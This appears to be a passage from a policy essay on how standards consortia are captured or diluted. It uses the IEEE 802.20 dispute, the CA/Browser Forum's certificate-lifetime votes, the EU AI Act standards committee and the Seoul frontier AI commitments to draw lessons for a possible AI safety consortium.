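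In July 2007 the overseers therefore gave each organisation a single vote, however many people it sent. The group then agreed without opposition to put its draft to a formal ballot, according to Microwave Journal's *IEEE modifies balloting procedures in IEEE 802.20*, and IEEE had approved the standard by June 2008. This is the most encouraging result among these cases, but it also followed the appointment of new officers and ten months of reorganisation, so it is hard to know how much the voting change contributed.

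The new system had its own weakness, because the rules never defined an organisation. James Gilb, one of the overseers, pointed this out in an exchange reproduced in Sherman's *Motion to return 802.20 to individual voting rights* (2008). In one ballot, the overseers had used their own judgement to combine several individuals into a single vote, and whoever makes that judgement can decide a close result. Gilb's *Ballot results, UC-EC motion to return 802.20 to normal operation* records that, after IEEE approved the standard, the overseers voted 9 to 0 to return to normal voting.

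An AI consortium would face the same question. A developer, the cloud company that invests in it and a start-up that builds on its models share some strong interests. Counting them as one member would be unfair when their interests differ, for example over who pays for an accident, but counting them as three gives the developer's side extra votes. Ownership is a fairly clear test, but companies can also side with a supplier that doesn't own any of them, as the Swedish case shows.

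Farrell and Simcoe note that many standards bodies have policies to balance the interests their member organisations represent, partly to attract neutral participants. Suppose a consortium allowed no interest group more than a third of the votes and required two thirds to pass a rule. No group could then pass or block a rule on its own. But if developers had 20 votes, the consortium would need at least 40 from other groups, such as customers, insurers and researchers, and many of those members might know little about the systems they were voting on.

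Even that cap might not have changed the vote against plastic conduit. The steel interests' 230 votes were 29% of the total at the 1980 meeting, below a limit of one third, and the rest of the winning side came from other members. A cap stops one group from deciding everything alone, but a much smaller number of recruits can still decide a close vote.

Rules like these also need someone to enforce them. IEEE could suspend the 802.20 working group and replace its officers because the IEEE Standards Board had authority over the group. An independent consortium may answer only to its members, so a firm with enough votes to dominate it may be able to vote down any rule that would prevent this. The founders would do better to adopt such rules while no one has a majority, but limits on votes won't restrain a member whose power comes from the others' dependence on its products.

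## When a few members dominate

The 802.20 affair shows why people distrust dominant members, but the economist Mancur Olson gave a reason to expect some good from them. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that a group is more likely to get something that benefits everyone if one member gains enough from it to pay for it alone.

Suppose a shared programme for testing AI models would cost 30 and be worth 100 to the industry. If ten equal firms would each get 10 of that benefit, none will pay the 30 alone. If one firm would get 40, it can pay the full cost and still gain 10. The small firms then get their share free, which Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small.

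The large firm will still tend to buy too little testing. If a second round of tests cost 50 and was worth another 100 to the industry, but only 40 of that went to the large firm, it would stop after the first round. Recruiting small firms doesn't change this as long as the large firm's gain stays the same. Recruiting a second large firm might make things worse, since each could wait for the other to pay.

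Olson's argument covers things that one member can supply alone. A large developer can pay for tests that everyone can use, but it can't make a careless rival use them without some power over that rival. Browser makers have this kind of power over the companies that issue website certificates.

### How browser makers overruled a vote

A website certificate is a file that helps a browser confirm it has reached the real site and not an impostor. Companies called certificate issuers supply these files, and a browser accepts them only from issuers its maker has chosen to trust.

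The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group that writes common rules for certificate issuers, counts votes in two classes. A proposal needs two thirds of the votes cast by issuers and a majority of those cast by the makers of browsers and other software that relies on certificates. Abstentions don't count towards either threshold.

One of the Forum's rules limits how long a certificate can last. Long lifetimes are risky because someone who sells a web address may still hold a valid certificate for it and could impersonate the new owner until it expires. They also slow down security fixes. According to Mozilla's *Reducing TLS Certificate Lifespans to 398 Days* (2020), phasing out certificates with one weak type of signature took five years because they could last that long. Shorter lifetimes mean more frequent replacements, a burden that falls mainly on website owners and the issuers that serve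 them.

The limit on certificate lifetimes was originally 60 months and later 39. The CA/Browser Forum cut it to 825 days in *Ballot 193* (2017). Google then proposed 398 days, or about 13 months.

| Vote | Proposed limit | Issuers: yes, no, abstain | Browser side: yes, no, abstain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 398 days | 11, 20, 2 | 7, 0, 0 | Failed |
| July 2020 | 398 days, with other browser rules | 15, 4, 1 | 5, 0, 1 | Passed |
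| April 2025 | 47 days by March 2029 | 25, 0, 5 | 4, 0, 0 | Passed |

The first proposal had unanimous support among browser makers but only 35% support among issuers, according to CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019). It would have lost 20 to 18 even if the Forum had counted all the votes together. One of the issuers in favour was Let's Encrypt, whose certificates already lasted only 90 days, so it would not have had to change anything to meet the new limit.

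Apple then imposed the limit on its own. At the Forum's February 2020 meeting, it announced that Safari would reject any certificate issued from 1 September that lasted longer than 398 days. Entrust, an issuer that had voted against the limit five months earlier, warned in *Apple announces 398 day maximum certificate lifetime* (2020) that Apple might also stop trusting issuers of such certificates.

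Safari had only about 18% of the browser market, but in *Certificate lifetime capped to 1 year from Sep 2020*, the security researcher Scott Helme thought this was enough to force the change, and he expected other browser makers to follow. A website normally shows the same certificate to all its visitors, and few site owners would accept nearly a fifth of them getting an error message. The strictest major browser therefore sets the limit for everyone, rather than the most lenient one.

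By July, Mozilla had surveyed the issuers it trusted, and all of them planned to comply with the 398-day limit. Mozilla also said it would pursue the limit through its own policy if the Forum voted it down again. This time the issuers approved it, by 15 votes to 4. Seven of the 15 had voted no in 2019, according to that year's list of votes and the one in CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC031* (2020). If those seven had voted no again, the proposal would have lost by 11 votes to 8.

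The seven may not have changed their minds about the limit, since they would have to follow it anyway and the ballot contained many other rules. One issuer, HARICA, voted yes but called the limit controversial in *VOTING BEGINS* (2020). But a common text had practical advantages. Issuers would no longer have to piece together the strictest rules of several browsers, and independent auditors would check requirements that had previously appeared only in the browser makers' own policies.

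Blocking the 2019 proposal gained the issuers only a five-month delay. The proposal would have taken effect in April 2020, and Apple's limit began that September.

No issuer opposed the much bigger cut to certificate lifetimes in 2025. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) lists six of the 2019 opponents among the yes votes and three among the abstentions. Better software for replacing certificates automatically may have won them over, or they may have expected Apple, which proposed the cut, to impose it regardless. The vote did give them time to prepare, with almost four years' notice of the schedule's final step, compared with about six months' notice from Apple in 2020. According to SSL.com's *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020*, the company has issued 198-day certificates since March 2026 and will move to 100 days in March 2027.

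### Why the browsers' power improved security

Apple's threat worked partly because a certificate's lifetime is easy to check. Every certificate contains its start and end dates, so a browser needs no other information to reject one that lasts too long. Public logs also let outsiders find violations. After the limit took effect, Sleevi reported in *GoDaddy* that the company had issued some certificates that exceeded it.

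The browser makers also wanted better security, because impostors would deceive their users. But others do most of the work of replacing certificates, and a company that doesn't bear the burden of a rule may demand too much. In the mailing-list discussion that began with Wilson's *About upcoming limits on trusted certificates* (2020), Paul Walsh worried about the time and money that shorter limits would require of website owners, who have no voting class in the Forum.

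Others objected to how Apple had acted. A dominant member can act faster than a committee, but it can also impose a rule without making it clear. Doug Beattie complained in the same discussion that Apple's email, support article and written policy didn't match, and asked how a new issuer was supposed to find the rule. Even Mozilla's Kathleen Wilson, who was ready to adopt the limit, would have preferred the Forum to agree on it.

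The Forum's double vote reduces one risk of growth. A hundred lenient new issuers could block a stricter rule, but they couldn't loosen an existing one without the browser side's consent or stop a browser maker from setting stricter rules of its own. This protection depends on a few companies, and their number can shrink. The browser side cast seven votes in 2019 and four in 2025. In another 2025 vote, on certificates that identify a software publisher, CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025) records a single vote on that side, from Microsoft. The proposal passed, but Microsoft alone could have blocked it.

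### Who could refuse an unsafe AI model

No company has quite the same power over AI developers. The nearest equivalent is probably a large cloud provider, since most developers need its data centres to train and run their models. But cloud providers earn more when customers use more computing power, and the biggest have other reasons to be lenient. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, and Google builds frontier models itself. A provider that cut off a careless developer might lose a customer and damage its own investment. If it cut off a rival, it would look as if it were using safety as an excuse.

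Apple and Google can remove an AI app from their app stores, but people can still use the same model through a website. The companies can more easily control what an app does on a phone than how its developer tested the underlying model.

Large customers such as banks and hospitals can refuse to buy a model. They have reason to demand models that keep data private and don't make expensive mistakes, but less reason to care whether the same model helps a stranger build a weapon. They also lack Safari's influence over what everyone else gets, because a developer can sell a cautious customer a restricted version of a model and offer a looser one elsewhere, whereas a website needs one certificate that works for all its visitors.

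Insurers' interests are closer to the public's because they pay for accidents. But they pay only up to the policy limit, so a disaster that costs a hundred times the limit is no worse for them than one that just reaches it. Developers can also go without insurance unless a law or a customer requires it.

Governments can ban the sale of a model, and they are accountable for harm to people who never bought it. But they also want economic growth and military advantage, so they care about safety less consistently than a browser maker cares about certificates being genuine.

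All of these gatekeepers would have trouble judging whether a model is safe, because they can't read safety directly the way a browser reads an expiry date. A cloud provider could at most ask for an auditor's approval, perhaps from an auditor accredited by the planned frontier standards authority. And a developer that uses a dangerous model only internally, on its own computers, doesn't need a store, a customer or an outside cloud provider to accept it.

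### Buying a seat, and meeting elsewhere

In most consortia, a few members dominate through board seats rather than control of a browser. Top-tier members often pay for their own seats, while the lower tiers elect a few directors between them. Suppose ten top-tier members each appoint a director and 300 lower-tier members elect two. The ten hold 83% of the board, and would still hold 83% if the lower-tier membership doubled to 600.

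Tiers like these stop newcomers from voting down a standard, but they give power to the firms that can afford it, which may not be the careful ones. In the earlier example of nine firms, majority voting produced a standard of 5. If only the three firms that prefer 9, 8 and 7 bought voting seats, they would choose 8. If the buyers were the firms that prefer 9, 4 and 2, they would choose 4, which is lower than the full group's 5. Selling seats can therefore weaken a standard even if no new members join, and an expensive seat is most attractive to firms that would lose a lot under a strict rule.

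Firms can also gain influence by meeting outside the body that makes the decision. In *Competing Through Cooperation* (2008), Aija Leiponen studied companies in the Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which writes standards for mobile telephony. She followed the same companies over time to separate the effect of their outside connections from lasting differences between them. Companies that took part in outside industry consortia contributed more to new 3GPP specifications. Connections in those consortia with other companies active in setting standards were especially helpful.

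The study measures contributions, so it can't show whether the well-connected companies made the specifications better or merely more convenient for themselves. But it suggests that a newcomer with a full vote may still join after the important discussions have taken place. If the members of a small frontier group agreed on a draft before taking it to a wider consortium, adding members to the consortium would do little to change the text.

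### Who writes Europe's AI standards

A dispute over the European Union's AI Act involves both problems, unequal resources and decisions made elsewhere. The Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, including some used in education and the courts. The European Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the details, and they gave the job to a joint committee called JTC 21. Once the Commission approves the resulting standards, a company that follows them will be legally presumed to comply with the requirements they cover.

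CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the committee's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to compile one, mostly from LinkedIn profiles. Its *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people, of whom 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society.

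The count is stronger evidence that business has a large presence than that American technology giants dominate. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American corporations, or about 13 of the 143 people in the sample, while more than half worked for European ones. The sample is incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at over 200. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who listed their membership, but consultants have an obvious commercial reason to advertise theirs.

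The European Commission's answers about industry's share of participants have changed. In January 2025 it accepted that industry made up the majority and said that technical standards need industry's knowledge. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts, based on a questionnaire launched in March 2025.

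Much of the disagreement may be about consultants. If the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample had described themselves as independent, industry's share would drop from 55% to 38%, and both sides could be right about the same committee. Consultants don't have to tell the public who is paying them. IEEE required participants in its 802.20 group to disclose who was paying them, while the code of conduct at CEN and CENELEC restricts members from revealing one another's affiliations.

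Numbers are an imperfect guide to influence. National delegations vote on strategic decisions and on draft standards, and a multinational can join the national standards body of each country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who made similar points and turned out to have the same line manager. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people keep up with the work and at most five write the text. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, although delegation heads must present the position their national body has agreed.

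Adding experts from civil society may therefore change the discussion more than the votes. The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, but none of them can vote. They still have some influence over the drafting. For example, the small-business organisation convenes the working group responsible for the risk and quality management standards.

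That working group was the clearest test of whether large companies could weaken the text. According to an unnamed expert on the committee, American technology companies pushed to use an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management. The standard mainly addresses risks to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights. The committee agreed to go through the standard line by line and depart from it where necessary, and the Commission later ruled it unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement.

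The companies lost that argument, but it delayed the start of work on the quality management standard by more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies wanted such delays, but they offered no direct evidence of intent. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the late standards as a key factor in the EU's decision to postpone its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. A company that wanted to avoid the rules would have gained more from the delay than it lost in the standard's text.

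Gardhouse and colleagues also criticise the content of the standards, which offer ways to measure an AI system's accuracy but don't say how accurate it must be before a company can sell it. This leaves a lot to the developer's judgement, which an industry-dominated committee might prefer. But a standard that covers many kinds of system may also struggle to set a threshold, because an acceptable error rate for one could be dangerous in another.

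In November 2026 the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission. The Ombudsman noted that the Commission reviews the standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more open (summarised in European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

That review makes the Commission the gatekeeper, much as Apple was for certificates. It has already used that role to reject ISO/IEC 42001, and a February 2025 review of all the drafts found further problems. But Apple had a specific number to require when the issuers voted no, and could enforce it within months. The Commission can legally write its own specifications if the committee's work falls short, yet in February 2026 it had no plans to do so and was considering guidance to fill the gap. Until the Commission has its own text, rejecting a weak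 standard leaves companies with no standard, and the Commission still depends on the committee to write a better one.

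## How wide agreement is bought in the wording

Europe's draft AI standards describe how to measure a system's accuracy without setting a level it must reach. Wording like this can win over reluctant firms without a vote to weaken the standard, because each firm can read the text as requiring roughly what it already does.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, use most of the common drafting devices. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, which is a policy for handling severe risks from its models, before the next summit, held in France in early 2025. Four more companies joined later, the last of them by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

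### The wording of the Seoul commitments

The simplest way to win wide agreement is to use a weaker verb. The full text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) contains "should" eight times and never uses "shall"; its stronger word is "will". Companies "will" set thresholds at which the risks from a model become intolerable, but they only "should" explain how they chose the thresholds, take advice from trusted outsiders and give examples of what would cross the line. A company that publishes a threshold without explaining it has ignored a recommendation but can still say it kept its promise.

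A California law, Senate Bill 53, addresses similar topics but uses a stricter verb. Large frontier developers "shall write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to the extract in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

Other phrases make part of a rule optional. Under the Seoul text, companies explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in assessing their risks. A company can comply by writing that none of these groups take part. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times. In one case, companies agree to assess a model's risks before release, but each company decides whether to assess them before and during training too.

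A rule can also require a process without requiring a result. Seoul signatories set out the "processes they intend to follow" if a model crosses a threshold, so they must have a plan, but the wording doesn't require the plan to be good. The White House commitment of September 2026 has the same gap, because its auditors will check whether controls work as each company intended.

The most important choice in the wording is to let each company set its own risk thresholds. The Seoul text refers to risks that "would be deemed intolerable" but doesn't specify who decides. Freshfields, a law firm, reads it as the company itself, and Tech Monitor reported that the signatories had not agreed on a common, precise definition. The document's strongest promise depends on these thresholds, because companies agree not to develop or deploy a model at all if they can't keep its risks below them. Each company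 also judges for itself whether it has done so. A company could keep this promise without giving anything up by setting thresholds that its models were unlikely to reach.

Common thresholds were at least thinkable at the time. At the same summit, governments agreed to develop shared ones, according to the UK government.

Some texts exempt firms by how they define the models covered. The Seoul commitments cover only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Under a literal reading, a company a year behind the leaders could sign and have no obligations for any model it sells, apart from publishing a framework. The White House had dropped a similar definition when it added signatories in September 2023.

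Drafters can also divide a text into parts and let companies sign only some of them. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and a company can sign one without the others. The Code is a way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, so a company that skips a chapter must still obey the corresponding part of the law and show this some other way. A voluntary consortium's chapters usually aren't backed by law. If all twenty members sign the chapter on sharing research and only five sign the one on pausing development, the group can still advertise twenty members.

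None of this proves that the Seoul drafters weakened the wording to get companies to sign. The final text doesn't show who asked for which phrase. Drafters who didn't know where to set a threshold would also have written something vague, and the text cites "the evolving state of the science" as a reason for companies' approaches to change.

### What the twenty companies produced

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that hadn't: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices instead. METR didn't count Samsung's published framework, which covers AI that runs on users' devices.

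METR also recorded which elements each framework contained. The table sorts its findings by when the companies signed.

| | Original 16 companies | 4 later companies |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | 10 | 2 |
| Set capability thresholds | 8 | 1 |
| Gave conditions for halting deployment | 9 | 0 |
| Gave conditions for halting development | 6 | 2 |
| Did all of these | 6 | 0 |

The Seoul text calls for every element in the table, and six of the twenty companies had provided them all: Anthropic, Google, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Even this count is generous, because it covers whether each element is present, not how demanding it is.

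The soft wording carried over into the companies' own policies. xAI's framework describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

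Even the more specific thresholds are hard to compare. One of OpenAI's applies when a model gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta's depend on whether AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, which leaves open what to compare the model with. OpenAI's baseline is fixed, but if Meta compared its model with those already on the market, a model no more dangerous than a rival's might not cross the threshold, however dangerous both were. Several companies could then take turns releasing slightly more dangerous models without crossing their own thresholds or changing their policies. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

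Companies also change the wording. METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic published version 3.0 in February 2026 and has since reached version 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*, so the counts in the table may be out of date. The Seoul text permits such revisions but requires companies to explain them publicly. This is one of its clearest requirements, and the companies that weakened commitments without a clear justification seem to have broken it.

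Penalties could make the wording vaguer. If a developer violates its own framework, California can fine it up to $1 million, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Breaking a specific promise is easier to prove than breaking a vague one, so a cautious company lawyer might recommend vague wording.

The EU Code narrows companies' freedom a little. Its signatories still define their own risk tiers, but the tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. However, a company can set that tier very far above the model's current level.

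### Ten principles with room for everyone

The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 are much broader than either text. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists all ten. One is that "prudence at the frontier is common sense", and another is that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design". KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* (2026) objects that almost any product could meet the latter, because nobody has defined the test. However, the drafters' aim was "not to prescribe a regulatory system", according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026).

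It is unclear whether any company formally signed. LaCasse, citing the BBC, reports that several leading developers did. KBY Technologies cites a report that none did, in which royal sources called the companies' involvement "voluntary support". The Ditchley Foundation named participants but published no list of signatories with its announcement. The confusion is possible partly because signing would have changed little about what a company had to do.

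Outsiders also can't tell which proposals, if any, the participants dropped to reach wide agreement, because they can't see the earlier drafts. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that the participants negotiated in confidence, and the King mentioned "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement".

The principles could still be of some use. Thesis9 argues that campaigners and regulators can cite them against a company that behaves badly. Each principle also comes with practical implications, some of them fairly specific. For example, if AI plays a part in a high-stakes decision about someone's health, education, security or treatment by the courts, they should be able to take the matter to a human being.

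### When firms should have different rules

A good defence of flexible wording is that companies carry different risks. Cohere's framework concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. These may well be more likely harms than biological weapons for a company that mainly sells AI to businesses. But Seoul signatories promised a framework "focused on severe risks", and Cohere's counts as published even though it covers a somewhat different subject. Stelling and colleagues gave it 8%, their lowest score.

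A uniform rule can also be irrelevant to some of the firms it covers, like the 2023 White House commitment to protect model weights. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring commitments to particular companies or to a layer of the supply chain, such as firms that train models or firms that build products on them. The White House commitment could sensibly have exempted companies that don't train models. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting weights, but the exemption wouldn't have applied to all of them, because they included Meta, Cohere and Stability AI, which train models.

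Vague wording is easier to defend when nobody knows the right answer, and the scores from Stelling and colleagues are a rough guide to where this is true. In analysing and evaluating risk, a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score only 39%, so the whole industry may lack the knowledge to do much better. In governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, such a company would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero, though appointing one requires no scientific breakthrough. Loose wording about governance therefore looks much more like a concession to reluctant firms.

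### Letting firms choose a level

A consortium can also offer several levels of the same standard, so that strict and lenient firms can both join. As in Gilligan's pollution treaty, the lenient members then needn't hold the others back. But some strict members may move to a more lenient level.

In the earlier example of nine firms, five founders set a standard of 7 by majority vote, and admitting four lenient firms lowered it to 5. Suppose the founders instead keep 7 as an upper level, add a lower level of 4, and let each firm choose whichever is closer to what it prefers. The founders that prefer 9, 8, 7 and 6 stay at 7. The founder that prefers 5 moves to 4, and so do all four newcomers.

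The average is now 5.3, slightly better than a single standard of 5, and four firms remain bound to a strict standard. But one founder has dropped from 7 to 4 without any vote to weaken the rules. If safety depends on the least careful firm, the group is worse off than under the single standard, because its minimum is 4 instead of 5.

Levels work better when they depend on what a company builds. Under its framework, Microsoft rates a model's dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, and uses the rating to decide on safeguards. A company under such a scheme can't simply choose an easier level. But it can still underrate its own model, so a consortium would want someone other than the developer to do the rating.

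The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards, has had seven graded levels for decades. The levels indicate how thoroughly a laboratory examined a product, which is not quite the same as how secure it is. Member countries used to accept one another's certificates up to level 4. In 2014 they lowered the limit to level 2, except for products tested against detailed requirements that the members had developed together.

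The upper levels remained, and some European countries still accepted one another's high-level certificates for smart cards and similar devices. For most products, though, a high-level certificate lost much of its value abroad. The reform was meant to make results from different laboratories easier to compare, and a precise requirement for one kind of product can be more useful than a high grade on a general scale, so the change wasn't simply dilution. But it does show that a strict level can remain in a standard after most of the group has stopped relying on it.

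### Who would have to change

Useful differentiation and dilution can be worded identically. One way to tell them apart is to check whether the text makes any firm do something it otherwise wouldn't.

Much of the Seoul text does poorly on this test. The eight current best practices in its opening section, such as attacking one's own models to find flaws, match the eight White House commitments of 2023 almost item by item. Nine of the sixteen original Seoul companies had already signed the White House commitments. NCC Group, a cybersecurity company, observed that the main outcomes were in line with what most frontier developers were already doing.

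The promise to publish a framework has worked better. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies, and the December 2025 version covered twelve. Some of the nine additional companies probably wouldn't have written one without the Seoul commitments. The commitments don't explain the whole increase, since by then the EU had begun to require such frameworks and California had passed a law that would require them from January 2026.

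The same test can be applied to a single phrase by replacing the soft wording with a strict version and checking which firms would have to do more. Exempting companies that have no models from a rule on protecting model weights is harmless, because they would have nothing to protect even if the rule covered them. If companies had to accept a common threshold for biological weapons, those with the loosest thresholds would have to add safeguards or hold back a model, so letting companies choose their own is a real concession, whatever the reason for it.

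A rule that changes nothing today may still be worth having if it stops a company from abandoning a good practice later. That works only if the rule is hard for the company to revise, but the Seoul text lets each company rewrite its own framework as long as it explains why.

Nobody can observe what a company would have done without signing, but a consortium could collect better evidence than exists now. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after making a commitment, companies report what they did to meet each part of it. If members also recorded their existing practices on the day they signed, outsiders could compare the two. Of the Dumfries principles, the right to appeal to a human is the most likely to produce a visible change. But the hospitals, courts and schools that use AI to make decisions would do most of the work of providing appeals, and the developers that helped write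 the text would do much less.

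## Leaving, refusing to join and founding a rival

A firm that fails to soften a rule through a vote or a change of wording can refuse to join the group, leave it, or found a rival. The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Unhappy members of an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. A complaint carries more weight if the member might leave, but a member that can leave easily has less reason to complain. Hirschman also observed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, even though their complaints would have done the most good.

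A safety consortium can lose both critics who find its standard too weak and firms with high costs that find it too strict.

### When a threat to leave works

Suppose a consortium has a standard of strictness *θ* and a rival group has a weaker one, *θᵣ*. The consortium's name is worth *V* to a firm, the rival's name is worth *Vᵣ*, and each unit of strictness costs the firm *k*. If the two groups charge the same fees and the firm now does no more than the rival requires, it will stay in the consortium as long as

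θ ≤ θᵣ + (V − Vᵣ)/k

Suppose the consortium's standard is 7, the rival's is 4, and each unit costs the firm 2. Moving to the rival would save the firm 6. If the consortium's name is worth 4 more to the firm than the rival's, the firm gains 2 by moving, so its threat to leave is credible. The consortium can keep the firm by cutting its standard to 6, without matching the rival's 4. If the consortium's name is worth 8 more, the firm would stay even at a standard of 8, so its threat is not credible.

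A firm's credible threat to leave lowers the standard only if the other members would rather weaken the rule than lose the firm. They might weaken it to keep a frontier developer, because the rule would no longer cover a large share of the risky activity if that developer left. Losing a small, careless firm, by contrast, could improve the group's reputation. Weakening the rule may also drive out members that joined because it was strict.

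A firm that stays out, as Meta did with the EU's Code of Practice, can bargain in the same way without having to explain a resignation. If a consortium softens its draft to attract such a firm, outsiders won't see a vote to weaken the text or a member leaving.

### The friendliest body that still persuades

The value of a group's name depends on what outsiders infer from it. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyses how a company chooses the body that will judge its technology. Forum shopping means choosing, or founding, the body most likely to approve what the company already does.

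In the model, a user who adopts the technology gains *a + b + c*. Everyone can see *a*, the technology's basic appeal. Only the standards body can discover *b*, its hidden quality. The company chooses *c*, its concessions to users, such as cheap patent licences, and its profit *π* falls as it concedes more. Bodies differ in the weight *α* that they give to the company's profit. A body endorses the technology if

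a + b + c + απ(c) ≥ 0

A friendlier body has a higher *α* and so accepts lower hidden quality. Users know this and discount its endorsement. The company therefore looks for the friendliest body whose endorsement will still persuade users.

Suppose a proposal's hidden quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, and users adopt a proposal only if they expect its quality to be at least 6. Endorsement by a body that approves everything won't persuade them, because the average proposal is a 5. A body that rejects anything below 2 approves 80% of proposals, and those average 6, so the company seeks its endorsement. If users require an expected quality of 8, the company needs a body that rejects anything below 6 and approves only 40%.

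By the same logic, a company that users already trust concedes little and uses a lenient body. Suppose a concession worth 1 to users would cut the company's profit from 10 to 7. When users demand 6, the concession lets the company use a body that approves everything, but its expected profit drops from 8 to 7. When users demand 8, the concession lets it use a body that approves 60%, and its expected profit rises from 4 to 4.2.

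Gill and Sgroi (2011), in *The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer*, let the company change its price after the verdict and find a more extreme result, in which the company picks either the toughest test available or the softest. Passing a tough test lets it charge much more, and cutting the price limits its losses if it fails a soft one. The toughest test is more profitable when customers start out doubtful and can learn little for themselves, which Gill and Sgroi associate with innovative products. The softest is more profitable when customers can already judge the product well.

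This gives some hope for AI, since many customers can't judge a new system's safety. But neither model includes bystanders. Competition between bodies maintains only the standards that users care about. For dangers that fall on other people, a body has to persuade a government or an insurer, and its standards need only be as strict as they demand.

### Critics who walk out

The digital rights organisation Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020, after about a year as a member. Large technology companies had formed the Partnership in September 2016, and it had more than 100 members by the time Access Now left, according to *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020), a news article reposted by abangtechco. Access Now complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" and said it had seen no change in the attitude of member companies. It also wanted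 outright bans on technologies such as facial recognition for mass surveillance, and accepted that the Partnership's publications could never match that position.

Access Now didn't blame the Partnership's growth. More than half of the members were by then non-profit, civic or human rights groups. If Access Now was right, these groups lacked influence despite being the majority. Outsiders can't easily check this because, as VentureBeat reported, the Partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers. The Partnership's executive director, Terah Lyons, replied that it worked closely with technology companies to change their behaviour.

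The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), another digital rights group, left the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) after losing a vote. W3C writes standards for the web, and in 2013 it took on Encrypted Media Extensions, which let a browser play encrypted video by working with copy-protection software. Many countries' laws forbid bypassing such software, even to look for security flaws. EFF offered to drop its opposition if members promised to use those laws only alongside another legal claim, such as copyright infringement. This would have protected security researchers and people who adapt video for disabled viewers, but W3C's leadership rejected the proposal.

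Tim Berners-Lee, W3C's director, approved the standard in July 2017 without the promise. According to Mercier (2017), EFF then gathered the support of more than 5% of members, which triggered a vote on the decision. W3C (2017) reported 108 votes for publishing the standard, 57 against and 20 abstentions. The Outline's *Battle for the web* puts the total membership at 463, so about 60% of members took no part in the vote. EFF resigned on the day W3C published the standard.

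The voting rule may have mattered. Supporters had 65.5% of the votes cast for or against, so they would have been two votes short if publication had required two thirds. The question put to members also mattered. EFF objected that W3C had never asked members about the promise itself, and some of the 108 who voted for publication might have supported it.

It is harder to establish whether new members changed the result. Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved* (2017), which is openly hostile to the standard, describes the film industry's trade association as a relatively new member that insisted on copy protection. But W3C kept individual votes secret, so outsiders cannot compare how newer and older members voted. W3C also had a serious argument for the standard, which was that people would watch encrypted video anyway and that the browser was safer than the separate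 plug-ins they had been using.

EFF's departure removed only one vote, but EFF had also drafted the compromise and organised W3C's first appeal against a director's decision. The members that had voted with it would have to find someone else to do that work.

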